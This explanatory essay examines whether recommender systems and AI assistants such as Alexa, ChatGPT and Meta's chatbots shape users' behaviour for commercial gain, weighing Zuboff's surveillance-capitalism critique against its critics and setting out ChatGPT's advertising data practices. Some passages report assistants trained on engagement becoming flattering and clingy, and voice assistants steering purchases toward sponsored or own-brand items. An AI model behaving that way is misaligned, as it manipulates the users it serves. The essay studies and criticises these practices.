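# Do recommendation systems and AI assistants change users' behaviour for commercial ends? The evidence and the privacy critique

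## How recommendation and assistant products learn from users and earn money

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, such as posts in a feed, videos, or products in an online shop. A voice assistant answers spoken requests; Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant are the best known. An AI assistant is a product that people converse with by typing or speaking, built on a large language model (a program trained on a vast body of writing to generate text). Examples include ChatGPT, Gemini and Alexa+, the rebuilt version of Alexa. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.ai, are AI assistants that companies sell as friends or partners.

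Recommendation and assistant products all collect interaction data, which records what users say, click, play, buy, rate or ignore. Many of the companies behind them earn more when users buy, watch or stay. Privacy critics, including the social theorist Shoshana Zuboff, argue that this combination lets companies modify people's behaviour for profit without their knowledge or real consent.

### From ranked feeds to assistants with memory

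Early social media feeds showed people posts from the accounts they followed. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes how feeds moved over two decades from that design to one in which posts spread when contacts reshared them, and then to one in which software picks posts by predicted interest. Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, and TikTok's main page relies almost entirely on prediction. Order matters even in a feed of friends' posts, because few people reach the end. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

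Recommendation systems have also changed what they predict. Netflix first predicted star ratings, and in 2006 it launched a $1 million competition to improve those predictions. YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click until 2012, when it switched to expected watch time after clickbait thumbnails had spread across the site.

Amazon released the first Echo speaker in 2014. A speaker without a screen cannot display a page of results, so its assistant usually has to choose one answer. ChatGPT followed in late 2022 and made open-ended conversation with software common. Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025 and reported over 600 million Alexa devices (Amazon, 2025). The company advertises that Alexa+ draws on what customers have bought, played and watched, and that it can remember details such as a daughter being vegetarian when a parent plans dinner. With long-term memory, interaction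 data can include what people tell an assistant about their interests, often with their reasons, whereas a feed has to infer interests from clicks.

### One spoken request

Software on an Amazon Echo speaker checks incoming sound for the acoustic pattern of the wake word, usually "Alexa". When it detects a match, the speaker turns on a light and starts streaming audio to Amazon's servers, including a fraction of a second from before the wake word, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. A more powerful program on the servers then checks for the wake word again and ends the stream if it doesn't find it.

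The servers then transcribe the recording, and other software works out what action the words call for. In Alexa+, language models do much of this work. Amazon explains in its technical account of the product that language models do not operate other companies' services by themselves, so its engineers connected them to what it calls "experts", which are bundles of software and instructions, each for one type of task.

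The assistant then chooses a product. Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Alexa, in you, I trust!*, tested this step by playing 1,000 purchase requests to an Echo Dot connected to Amazon's Indian marketplace, before Alexa+ existed. When they asked for a twelve-pack of AAA batteries, Alexa described a single Duracell pack as "a top result" and gave its price, 550 rupees. It had already put the pack in the cart, and the customer could complete the purchase by saying "order it now". Alexa gave "Amazon's Choice" as the reason for its selection in 662 of the 1,000 requests and "a top result" in another 251. A customer who types the same request on a computer gets a ranked page of results and can compare products.

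The order leaves three kinds of record: the recording, the transcript, and data about the resulting action. In a study of tracking on Echo speakers, Iqbal (2023) points out that each supports different inferences. A voice can give clues to age, health or mood. A transcript may expose a private conversation. Even without either, a record that someone opened a health-related skill (an outside developer's app for Alexa) can be sensitive. Users can delete recordings and transcripts, but Amazon may keep other records, such as their product searches.

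Amazon uses those records of Alexa interactions to train its speech and language models, with people reviewing a very small sample. It may also use shopping requests to improve product search. It personalises recommendations and some advertisements too. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* gives the example of a customer who orders paper towels and may later see or hear advertisements for cleaning products.

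### Four routes from data back to behaviour

Data from a user's interactions can later influence that user through the advertisements a company shows, how it ranks options, how it trains an assistant to talk, and the defaults and unprompted suggestions it builds in.

When a product earns money from advertising, its software looks for the advertisement that each person is most likely to respond to. A contextual advertisement depends only on the current page or conversation, while a personalised one depends on a stored profile or history. On 16 December 2025, Meta began using conversations with its AI products to personalise content and advertisements (Meta, 2025). In its example, someone who chats about hiking may start to see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a mixture of both kinds, in which advertisements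 are matched to users based on the current topic, past chats and past reactions to advertisements. The company keeps advertisements separate from ChatGPT's answers.

**Ranking.** Most large feeds work in stages. The software selects candidate posts from a huge pool, scores each one, and assembles the feed, at which point the company inserts advertisements and makes other adjustments. The score normally predicts engagement, measured by clicks, time spent, messages or return visits. Companies would rather know whether a post will make someone loyal or content in a year's time, but Narayanan argues that nobody can trace such an outcome to one post. Clicks, by contrast, are recorded immediately and can be tied to a single post.

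The code that X (2026) has published for its "For You" feed shows the arithmetic. A model predicts the probability that the user will take each of a series of actions, among them liking, replying, lingering, blocking the author and reporting the post. The feed then ranks posts by a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. The choice of weights can change which post ranks first. In an invented example, a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a block −50. A post with a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a reply and 0.1% of a block scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. A more quarrelsome post, with chances of 6%, 3% and 0.2%, scores 0.06 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.26 and ranks above it. If the company cuts the weight of a reply to 1, the scores become 0.06 and −0.01, and the order reverses even though users' tastes have not changed.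 Advertisers pay for this kind of ranking indirectly, by buying the attention it holds. In a shop, the seller pays a commission, and the natural target for ranking is a completed sale.

**Manner of talking.** Companies build an AI assistant in steps. Simon Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, quotes OpenAI's outline, which begins with a model already trained on general text and continues with further training on ideal responses that people have written. Reinforcement learning follows: the model produces replies, a second program called a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. To build a reward model, developers commonly show annotators two replies to the same conversation and ask which is better. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, give the standard penalty that the reward model has to minimise:

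loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r is the score and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The penalty is small when the reply the annotator chose scores well above the other, and it grows as the gap closes or reverses.

Companies can also train assistants on feedback from users instead of annotators. OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to a ChatGPT update of April 2025. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a user would put a heart on a reply. During training, their assistant generated four candidate replies at a time and learned from the one that scored best. The score gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3 and the predicted heart 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The researchers then ran an A/B test, which assigns users at random to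 different versions of a product and compares the results. Hearts rose by 9.7% with a heart weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3, from a base of only about one heart per thousand messages. As the weight increased, the tone grew more "positive and bubbly" and helpfulness scores fell. When the researchers optimised too strongly for hearts, the model began repeating affectionate goodbyes.

Hearts don't earn companies money directly, but they correlate with continued use, which companies value. Han and colleagues found that a rise of ten percentage points in a new user's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds that the person was still active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who already liked the product may have given more hearts. In other work at Meta, Nie and colleagues targeted use more directly by trying to raise engagement with the company's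 social chat characters. The main reward came from annotators' judgements of which reply was more engaging, and a prediction of whether the user would write again within ten minutes helped select training examples. Seven of the eight successive models they released raised engagement in week-long A/B tests, the best by 8.8% on a measure of breadth and 19.4% on a measure of depth.

A company can use return visits to choose between finished versions of an assistant, even if it doesn't train the assistant on them. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), also at Meta, built a program that predicts whether a user will come back for a new session within six hours. They run each candidate version of an assistant on 4,832 fixed test cases and use the predictions to forecast the engagement that a live test would find. In 113 comparisons from eight later experiments,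 the forecast never predicted a gain where the live test showed a clear loss, or a loss where it showed a clear gain. Meta uses the forecast to pick training checkpoints and adjust the assistant's standing instructions, so versions that bring people back are more likely to reach a live test.

**Defaults and suggestions.** Amazon turns on voice purchasing and Hunches by default. Hunches uses device activity, past requests and location to suggest or take actions in the home, such as switching off a forgotten light. Alexa+ can tell users, without being asked, that a gift they wanted is on sale, and Amazon or the seller gains if they buy it. Chat products gain when users spend more time talking. *PaRT* (2025) describes a social chatbot that uses a profile of the user to start topics instead of waiting for a message. In a seven-day A/B test against chatbots that only responded, average dialogue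 time rose from 297 to 362 seconds, or about 22%.

### What each source of revenue rewards

| Source of revenue | Who pays | What raises income |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising sold per view | Advertisers | More time in front of advertisements |
| Advertising sold per action | Advertisers | More clicks and purchases |
| Commission on sales | Sellers | More completed orders, above all where the fee is high |
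| Subscription | Users | Renewals and upgrades |
| Device sales | Buyers | New devices and replacements |

According to a comparison of feed designs for the Knight First Amendment Institute, YouTube and TikTok typically charge advertisers by the view, which rewards long sessions. Facebook and X more often charge for actions such as a click or a purchase, which rewards getting users to act over merely keeping them on the platform. Advertising brings in around 98% of Meta's revenue, according to Neowin's *Meta will soon start using your chats with its AI*, so the company depends little on other customers.

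A commission gives a shop a reason to want a sale, but not necessarily of a particular product. The shop has a reason to favour some products when fees or margins differ between them, or when it owns one of the brands. When Dash and colleagues asked for a hiking backpack, they were offered a model from Amazon's own label, AmazonBasics, described as "Amazon's Choice". One reply is not evidence of a motive, and the backpack may well have been the best buy, but Amazon had a financial interest in the answer that an independent adviser would not have had.

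A subscription makes the user the customer, so it is often considered the cleanest model, but the company still needs the user to renew, and people may renew out of satisfaction or dependence. The company also pays for the computing power behind every reply, so a flat fee gives it no reason to want endless conversation for its own sake. A device maker that earns its money from hardware has the weakest interest in what happens after the sale. Few large companies fit only one row of the table. Amazon sells Echo speakers and earns money from both orders and advertisements. It charges $19.99 a month for Alexa+ but includes it in Prime, its shopping and streaming membership. Prime members' purchases can cover the cost of giving them the assistant.

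### Influence, steering and manipulation

An incentive to influence people is not in itself wrong, and the terms for different kinds of influence differ in how much wrongdoing they imply. Persuasion offers reasons or appeals that a person can weigh and reject. A nudge arranges options so that people predictably lean towards one, without removing the others or changing prices, as when a battery pack is already in the cart. Steering moves a choice towards an option that the company or a sponsor prefers, whether by persuasion, a nudge or other means. A habit is behaviour that past use makes more likely and that continues after the original reason has gone, as when someone keeps reordering by voice after finding a cheaper shop. Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, and philosophers disagree about whether it has to be hidden.

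Some influence is unavoidable. An assistant that can read out only one product will favour that product, however its makers choose it, and a person who asks for a recommendation is asking to be influenced. Steering may also serve the user, if the option that pays the company best is the one the user would have picked after an hour of comparison. An objection to steering therefore needs further grounds, such as that the system gives a false reason, conceals a payment, exploits a weakness, or uses data the user never agreed to give. For example, a smart speaker that adds decent batteries to the cart by default saves a busy parent a few minutes. But if the manufacturer had secretly paid for that placement and the speaker called the pack "a top result", the parent would have a complaint even if the batteries worked.

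## What the privacy critique claims, and the objections to it

Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, gave the privacy critique its best-known form in her theory of "surveillance capitalism". She means an economic system in which companies record people's private experience, turn the records into predictions and sell the predictions to other businesses. Her theory goes further than most complaints about privacy because it holds that competition to sell predictions eventually pushes companies to change people's behaviour.

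### From search logs to "economies of action"

Zuboff (2019), in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, begins with Google around 2001. Google logged what people did when they searched and at first used the logs only to improve its search results, so users got back the value their searches created. After the dot-com crash, investors wanted revenue, and Google began using the same logs to match advertisements to users. Zuboff uses the term "behavioural surplus" for the data a company holds beyond what it needs to improve its service. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

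Companies use this surplus to make what she calls prediction products, which are forecasts of what a person or group will do now or later. A simple example is a forecast that a certain person will click on an advertisement for running shoes. Users supply the raw material, and the buyers are advertisers and, increasingly, insurers, retailers and others.

Better predictions sell for more, so companies first collect more data, then more kinds of data. They extend collection from the web to streets, cars and homes, and from what people do to signs of how they feel, such as tone of voice. Eventually they find that the most reliable way to forecast behaviour is to shape it. Zuboff calls the advantage this gives them "economies of action". In an invented example, a company predicts that a household will order pizza on Friday and is right 60% of the time. If it sends a discount at six o'clock each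 Friday and the household then orders 80% of the time, the forecast is wrong half as often, although the company has learned nothing new about the household.

Zuboff's examples include a "buy" button that appears on a runner's phone as the endorphins rise, and an insurer that shuts down a car's engine when a payment is late. In the mobile game Pokémon Go, restaurants and shops paid for the game to lead players to their doors. She accepts that advertisers have always tried to shape what customers do, but she argues that sensors and software can now monitor and shape behaviour continuously, automatically and far more accurately.

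Much of Zuboff's evidence that such interventions work comes from people in the business. The chief data scientist of a national drugstore chain said, "You can make people do things with this technology", even if only 5% of them. Such remarks are good evidence of what companies are trying to do, but they don't show what customers would have done anyway. Breckenridge (2020), reviewing Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, found many compelling insights but judged that its main hypotheses were still speculative at the end.

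### Voices, nudges and intentions

Zuboff treats voice assistants such as Alexa and Google's Home speaker as a frontier case, describing them as supply chains for behavioural surplus that companies disguise as personalisation. In her account, every new skill or connected appliance gives Amazon another view of life at home, which is why the company wanted Echo speakers in nearly 5,000 rooms of a Las Vegas resort and in the ceilings of new houses. She claims that Amazon turns what it learns about living habits into predictions it can sell to services such as cleaners, plumbers and restaurants. She also cites an Amazon patent for an algorithm that would listen for words such as "love" or "bought" and respond with offers. But companies don't always build what they patent, and Amazon itself describes a much narrower use, in which an order for paper towels leads to advertisements for cleaning products.

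In *The Voice Catchers* (2021), the media scholar Joseph Turow argues that an industry is forming around what software can infer from how people speak, including their emotions and personality, and that call centres were among its early customers. Smart speakers give companies the same opportunity in the home. Turow thinks that their low prices and convenience accustom people to giving up their voices before they have considered what a voice reveals. Zuboff similarly expects companies to read people's moods from moment to moment in their tone and choice of words, according to Whitehead's (2019) review essay on *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*.

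Two legal scholars have described how a company could use such knowledge. Ryan Calo's *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014) starts from the observation that sellers have long exploited weaknesses most people share, for example by pricing something at $9.99. A company that records each customer's behaviour and designs the screen they shop on can also look for individual weaknesses, such as the time of day when a customer tends to give in. Karen Yeung's term "hypernudge" (2017) describes an arrangement of options that keeps changing in response to the person. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level nudges every diner in the same way, whereas a shopping app can keep trying arrangements on one customer, recording each response and adjusting the next screen, for as long as that person uses it.

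The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a way to judge these data flows. She argues that people expect information about them to travel in ways that suit the setting in which they gave it, more than they expect it to stay secret. She describes a flow by who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. For example, a patient expects a doctor to share test results with a specialist but not with an employer. Similarly, a person who asks an assistant for a daily reminder to take a migraine tablet expects the company's software to handle that fact. If the company then uses it to choose advertisements, it is using the fact for a new purpose, on terms the person may never have considered, even though the fact hasn't left the company.

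AI assistants give companies access to users' plans as well as their past behaviour. In *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024), Chaudhary and Penn predict a market in signals of people's intentions. In an example of theirs described by their university, Cambridge, an assistant recalls that a user mentioned feeling overworked and offers to book a cinema ticket they had discussed. Advertisers would bid for such chances to fulfil a user's intention, or to steer it while the user was still deciding.

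The researchers call this market an aspiration of the industry, and the early signs they list could also have harmless explanations. OpenAI asked in 2023 for data that expresses human intention, and in 2024 Apple gave developers tools that help Siri predict what a user may want to do next. An assistant can hardly be useful without working out what its user intends. OpenAI has since moved closer to such a market by testing advertisements matched to the current conversation and past chats. The prediction that companies will auction intentions before people have fully formed them goes well beyond these tests. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author on Schneier on Security, raises a more immediate worry. If an assistant recommends an airline, the traveller can't tell whether the airline suits the trip or pays for each mention.

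### Five claims that can come apart

The critics tend to present all this as one continuous process, but it contains at least five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Capture: companies collect more interaction data than their services need.
2. Inference: from these data they can work out things that users have not told them, such as moods, weaknesses and plans.
3. Influence: they use the data and the design of their products to move users' choices towards outcomes that make money.
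4. Habit: with repeated use, people stop noticing or reconsidering what a product does, so its influence lasts.
5. Consent: users have not agreed to any of this in a meaningful way.

A company could collect a lot of data and infer little from it, or infer accurately and still fail to change what anyone buys. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) recounts a case that illustrates the difference between inferring users' feelings and changing their behaviour. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook replied that it had never used the information to target advertisements.

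Influence doesn't require personal data either. An assistant that puts one pack of batteries in the cart affects the choice even of a stranger. Consent can be missing even when a company's influence is negligible, because people may object to the collection itself. Zuboff regards privacy policies and user agreements as meaningless and adds that many people can't realistically refuse. In an interview for Nesta, *Professor Shoshana Zuboff on Surveillance Capitalism Q&A*, she gives the example of parents who have to go online to find their children's homework. A complaint about privacy therefore needs only the claims about capture and consent, while the charge that companies modify behaviour for profit depends on the claim about influence.

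### The argument from autonomy

Even if companies influence users, critics still have to explain why that is wrong, since advertisers and shopkeepers influence people too. Susser and colleagues argue that some online influence is manipulation, and that manipulation damages autonomy, a person's capacity to make their own decisions for their own reasons.

1. Hidden influence: digital products can intentionally influence people in ways that they are not aware of and could not easily discover.
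2. Exploited vulnerabilities: this influence works by targeting weaknesses in how people decide, whether common biases or one person's fears and needs.
3. Lost authorship: people under such influence may pursue ends they have not chosen, or act for reasons that are not their own.
4. Conclusion: online manipulation harms autonomy, even when it leaves people better off.

Suppose a household has bought the same coffee through a voice assistant for a year. Someone says "order more coffee", and the assistant names the usual brand and adds it to the cart.

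So far nothing is hidden. The household hears which brand it is getting, knows why and can ask for another. If the brand pays the company to remain the default, the assistant may say exactly the same words, but the household has no easy way to find out about the payment. Habit makes it harder to separate hidden influence from open influence. Susser and colleagues argue that people stop paying attention to technology they use often, so its influence can become hidden through familiarity alone. But their own definition also requires that the influence be hard to discover, so it would not cover a household that has stopped paying attention but could learn the truth by asking one question.

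The second premise is harder to apply. Reordering relies on inertia, the tendency to accept whatever takes no effort, but it also spares the household a dull comparison it may not want to make. Susser and colleagues ask whether a nudge exploits a weakness or helps to correct it. They would have clear grounds for complaint if the assistant learned that this household never checks prices and began quoting it higher ones. Even then, their definition requires intent, and a system trained to increase revenue might start doing this without anyone planning it. A company that discovers the practice and lets it continue could reasonably be said to intend the result, but intent is harder to establish if the company never looks.

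For Susser and colleagues, authorship requires only that people could reflect on their reasons for a purchase and endorse them, not that they deliberate over every one. A household that chose the coffee for its taste and would choose it again is still making its own decision, even if nobody has thought about coffee for months. If it would drop the brand on learning of the payment, it has been acting on a false belief about why that brand keeps arriving. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation does harm even where the household would have picked the same coffee, because it damages how people decide and not only what they get. They allow that a large enough benefit can justify manipulation.

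The argument is therefore an objection to the sponsored and overpriced versions of the reorder but not to the plain one. All three can sound identical to the household. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) makes the same point about ChatGPT, whose users can't check whether the company has biased an answer towards a product because they have no access to its training.

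Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that a person can be both manipulated and autonomous, so showing that someone was manipulated does not by itself show that they lost autonomy. They imagine an app that helps people question social expectations and live by their own goals. One user, Cordula, examines her reasons with its help, gives up several old friends and trains for a triathlon. She endorses her new life on reflection, so she meets the usual conditions for autonomy, yet the app seems to have too much control over that life. Klenk and Hancock conclude that researchers need empirical tests to show when online technology reduces autonomy.

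Susser and colleagues could reply that an app which openly does what Cordula asked of it isn't manipulating her. That reply works only if manipulation has to be hidden, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. Some define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, others as pressure that falls short of coercion, and others as trickery. A companion app that openly pleads with a lonely user not to leave could be manipulative under either of the first two definitions. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, it manipulates the user only if the user fails to see what it is doing. This narrower definition makes cases easier to identify, but it seems to exclude some emotional pressure that works even when users can see it.

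### Is surveillance capitalism a new kind of capitalism?

The writer Evgeny Morozov thinks that Zuboff has mistaken ordinary capitalism for something new. In his review *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019), he traces her disappointment to earlier hopes that companies such as Apple would use technology to serve individual customers. According to a Spanish summary by cristobalrn (2021), he argues instead that technology companies, like all companies, want long-term profit, and that they collect data and modify behaviour when this helps them make it. Amazon uses data from its Kindle e-readers both to suggest books and to sell advertising, which doesn't fit Zuboff's division between companies that improve services and companies that extract a surplus. Uber lost billions of dollars for years in order to defeat its rivals, and the desire for data does little to explain that strategy.

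Morozov also argues that the theory is circular. Companies supposedly practise surveillance capitalism because surveillance capitalism requires it. The pizza example suggests he has a point. The company could have made its forecast more reliable by discouraging the household from ordering, but nobody would have paid for that, because the company wants sales and the more certain forecast is a by-product.

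Zuboff claims that competition over predictions has added new pressures to companies' ordinary competition for profit. If Morozov is right, she has misidentified the cause, but a household whose assistant steers it towards expensive coffee has the same complaint under either theory. The difference matters more for predicting what companies will do. On Morozov's account, a company will give up steering users whenever another source of income pays better, so a change in how it earns money should change what its products do.

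Rob Lucas, in a review for *New Left Review*, attacks the idea of a surplus. He argues that data can't be stolen in the way that goods can, because recording people's behaviour doesn't take it away from them. Improving a search engine doesn't use data up either, so there is no point at which the surplus begins. The same record of a search can be used to improve results and to select an advertisement. This is a serious problem for Zuboff's economics, but less so for the claim about capture. Contextual integrity depends on whether a company has used a particular record in a way that fits the terms on which someone gave it, which can be judged without measuring a surplus.

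Lucas also doubts that companies can be pursuing total control. Consumers have limited money, so each guaranteed sale leaves less for other advertisers. If a runner has $100 to spend, a platform can't guarantee that sale to two shoe companies. It earns more by predicting just well enough that both will pay to compete for the runner. This undermines Zuboff's language of certainty, but a platform can profit from influence that is far from certain. Raising the chance of a purchase from 2% to 3% would be worth a lot to an advertiser. Lucas worries less about advertisements than about what states can do with the same data, since people are free to walk away from a purchase. Critics who emphasise habit and the lack of alternatives would question how freely people can do so.

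### Monopoly, social harm and chosen personalisation

Cory Doctorow, a writer and digital-rights activist, accuses Zuboff of believing the industry's sales pitch. Companies that sell advertising have every reason to exaggerate how well it works. Doctorow (2020) doesn't accept that they have built a "mind-control ray" and attributes their power to monopoly instead. If a dominant search engine gives wrong answers, people will believe them because they look nowhere else. Companies also lock customers in by deciding which apps a device can run and who may repair it. His book *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* divides persuasion into segmenting, deception, domination and bypassing reason. Segmenting means finding people who are already likely to want something, so an advertisement shown to them may look powerful without having changed anyone's mind.

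Doctorow's distinction fits voice assistants well. When an assistant suggests a single product, the customer may accept it because the assistant offers no other, regardless of what the company knows about them. The remedy would then be competition and the freedom to switch. Zuboff, however, thinks breaking up a large company would only produce several smaller ones with the same business. Schneier on Security (2020) agrees with both and treats surveillance and monopoly as separate harms.

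Doctorow is right to be suspicious of sales claims, but not all company evidence is a sales claim. Meta ran A/B tests on chat characters to decide which version to release, and the tests recorded real changes in how much people used the product. Because they measured engagement rather than purchases, they can't show that Meta could get anyone to buy anything. Controlled experiments are needed to measure how much targeted advertising changes what people buy.

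In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2022), the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar object that critics concentrate too much on wrongs to individuals, such as a breach of one person's privacy or the manipulation of one choice. They argue that the same complaints are more convincing when they concern the structure of society. Suppose an assistant serves ten million households and shifts 2% of them from one coffee to another. Each of the 200,000 households that switch has lost very little, and some may prefer the new brand. But a rival coffee company may still close, and the assistant's maker has gained a power over the market that no one gave it. Benn and Lazar see the central problem as legitimacy, meaning who has the right to exercise such power and how others can hold them to account.

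This point is compatible with the accounts of Zuboff and of Susser and colleagues, which both describe harms to democracy as well as to individuals. It still requires evidence of influence, but it changes which effects matter, because an effect too small for any one user to notice could be important across a population. But a household seeking a refund needs to show what happened to its own order, and a theory of social power is of limited help with that.

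A more direct defence from companies is that personalisation serves people who chose it. Mark Zuckerberg, quoted by Susser and colleagues, wrote in 2019 that people who have to see advertisements want relevant ones, and that Facebook therefore needs to understand their interests. The argument has force in the coffee example. The household bought the assistant to save effort, and an assistant with no memory of past orders would save less. A critic who calls every remembered preference extraction overlooks this benefit.

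Susser and colleagues reply that personalisation also lets companies charge people different prices and find the moment when each person is easiest to tempt. Someone who agrees to let an assistant remember a brand has not agreed to let the brand pay for its place. The defence is therefore strongest where the company uses data for the purpose the user had in mind. It weakens as the company adds other uses, particularly if users don't know about them or would lose an important function by refusing. Whitehead quotes Zuboff's example of the Nest thermostat, where Google warned in the terms of service that customers who rejected them could lose functions and security, with consequences as serious as frozen pipes.

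## What companies disclose, and what regulators and courts have found

Privacy policies, guides for advertisers and court papers are the most direct evidence of what companies collect and how they allow themselves to use it. These documents mainly help assess the claims about capture and consent, though a few also contain sales figures.

### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Adults on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the US, see them in a labelled box below the answer. Plus and more expensive plans have no ads. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, dated 21 October 2026, reports that advertisers could use the service in 89 countries and that more than 100,000 had done so. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries, but its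 September figure of 63 plus the 26 new countries makes 89. The same article reports that OpenAI had only 20,000 advertisers in late August.

Revenue has grown quickly too. On 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced an annualised rate of $1 billion, which is the total for a year if revenue continues at its recent pace. Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules* reports that OpenAI expects $102 billion from advertising in 2030.

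According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), software starts choosing an advertisement by turning the chat into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It uses these to find possible matches among the available advertisements. The system also uses a language model to identify candidates from the chat.

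An auction then decides between them. OpenAI's advertising guide, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, calls it a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and recommends that advertisers who pay by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. In the usual form of such an auction, the software multiplies each bid by a relevance score, the highest product wins, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. For example, if someone is planning a camping trip, a car-hire company might bid $5 with a relevance of 0.4, which makes 2.0, and a tent shop might bid $3 with a relevance of 0.9, which makes 2.7. The tent shop wins although it bid less, and a click costs it 2.0 ÷ 0.9, or about $2.22.

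Advertisers can also have the system optimise for conversions, such as completed purchases, instead of views or clicks. OpenAI therefore earns more if it can tell which users are close to buying. This is a limited version of the market in intentions that Chaudhary and Penn predicted.

OpenAI has changed its account of how it ranks advertisements since the launch. In February, it wrote that when several advertisers matched a chat, it would show the most relevant one first. Its later help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, lists both relevance and advertisers' bids. According to the same page, OpenAI does not show advertisements near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, in Temporary Chats, or in accounts that it believes belong to people under 18. To identify those accounts, its software estimates users' ages from clues such as when they use ChatGPT and what they discuss, so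 OpenAI infers personal facts even to withhold advertisements.

### Whether past chats and memory count

Published accounts disagree about whether ChatGPT uses earlier conversations to choose advertisements. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported at the end of August that ChatGPT does not yet use what it remembers about users for this purpose. Zoltan (2026), in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, lists past chats and memory among the data that OpenAI can use.

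This is because the rules differ by region. Pogorelec's article doesn't mention a region, but it closely follows the notice that OpenAI emailed to European users on 15 August. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* (2026) quotes that notice at length. In the United States, OpenAI has used past chats since the February launch for people who have personalisation switched on. Zoltan found that this setting is on by default where OpenAI offers it.

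| Region | Setting | What can influence the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Personalisation on, with past chats and memory | Current chat, general location, language, past chats, memories and reactions to earlier advertisements |
| United States | Personalisation on, without past chats and memory | The same, minus past chats and memories |
| United States | Personalisation off | Current chat, general location and language |
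| United Kingdom | User has consented | Current chat, past chats, memories, reactions to earlier advertisements and data from advertisers |
| United Kingdom | User has not consented | Current chat and limited context, such as location and time of day |
| European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland | Personalisation not yet available | Current chat and limited context, such as location and device type |

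OpenAI has told users in the EEA and Switzerland that it will ask them to opt in before personalisation starts. Personalisation was not yet available there when Zoltan checked on 6 December 2026.

Turning personalisation off reduces the number of sources used to choose advertisements, but a single conversation can reveal a lot. Someone who would type only "cheap flights Lisbon" into a search engine might also tell ChatGPT that they have never flown before, have to leave on Friday and can't spend more than €200. An advertisement chosen from that chat alone is still contextual, but an advertiser's intermediary can learn more from the chat than from most web pages.

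### Data that OpenAI and advertisers exchange

OpenAI promises never to sell users' data to advertisers or let advertisers see users' conversations. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks. If a user messages an advertiser through an advertisement, the advertiser sees only those messages.

On 30 April 2026 OpenAI changed its US privacy policy to disclose for the first time that it may also receive information about users' purchases from advertisers, PPC Land (2026) reported. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists measuring and improving the effectiveness of advertisements as one purpose of using such data. The August version of OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) adds that data from advertisers and other partners help the company show more relevant advertisements. A purchase on another website can therefore affect which advertisements a person later sees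 in ChatGPT, at least where personalisation is available.

Much of this information comes through a pixel, a piece of code that an advertiser puts on its own website to report visits and orders. Zoltan's test of American telehealth sites found that OpenAI's pixel sent OpenAI the full address of a page about erectile dysfunction. OpenAI's rule against advertisements near health conversations covers only where advertisements appear, so a pixel on another company's website can collect health information without breaking the rule.

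Since 17 August, OpenAI has by default matched pixel reports with customer details that people type into advertisers' web forms. The details are hashed, which means software converts each one into a fixed string of characters. An email address is hard to recover from its hash, but the same address always produces the same hash, so two companies that both hold the address can recognise the same person without sending each other the address itself.

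OpenAI also gives social networks and advertising platforms cookie IDs, IP addresses and hashed email addresses or phone numbers so that they can show people ads for its products, according to its help page on marketing. It doesn't share conversations with them. In its American privacy policy, OpenAI says it doesn't "sell" personal data, and some state privacy laws treat this kind of sharing separately from selling and let people refuse it. The statement is accurate in the legal sense, but a user could easily take it to mean that no data leave the company. According to The Keyword, a trade newsletter, OpenAI switches marketing cookies on by default for free users.

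In August, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) described further tools, including custom audiences, which typically let an advertiser target people on its own customer list. OpenAI had promised safeguards against narrow targeting in its February announcement. Custom audiences are compatible with that promise if they have to be large, but their introduction shows how quickly OpenAI has adopted the methods of older advertising platforms.

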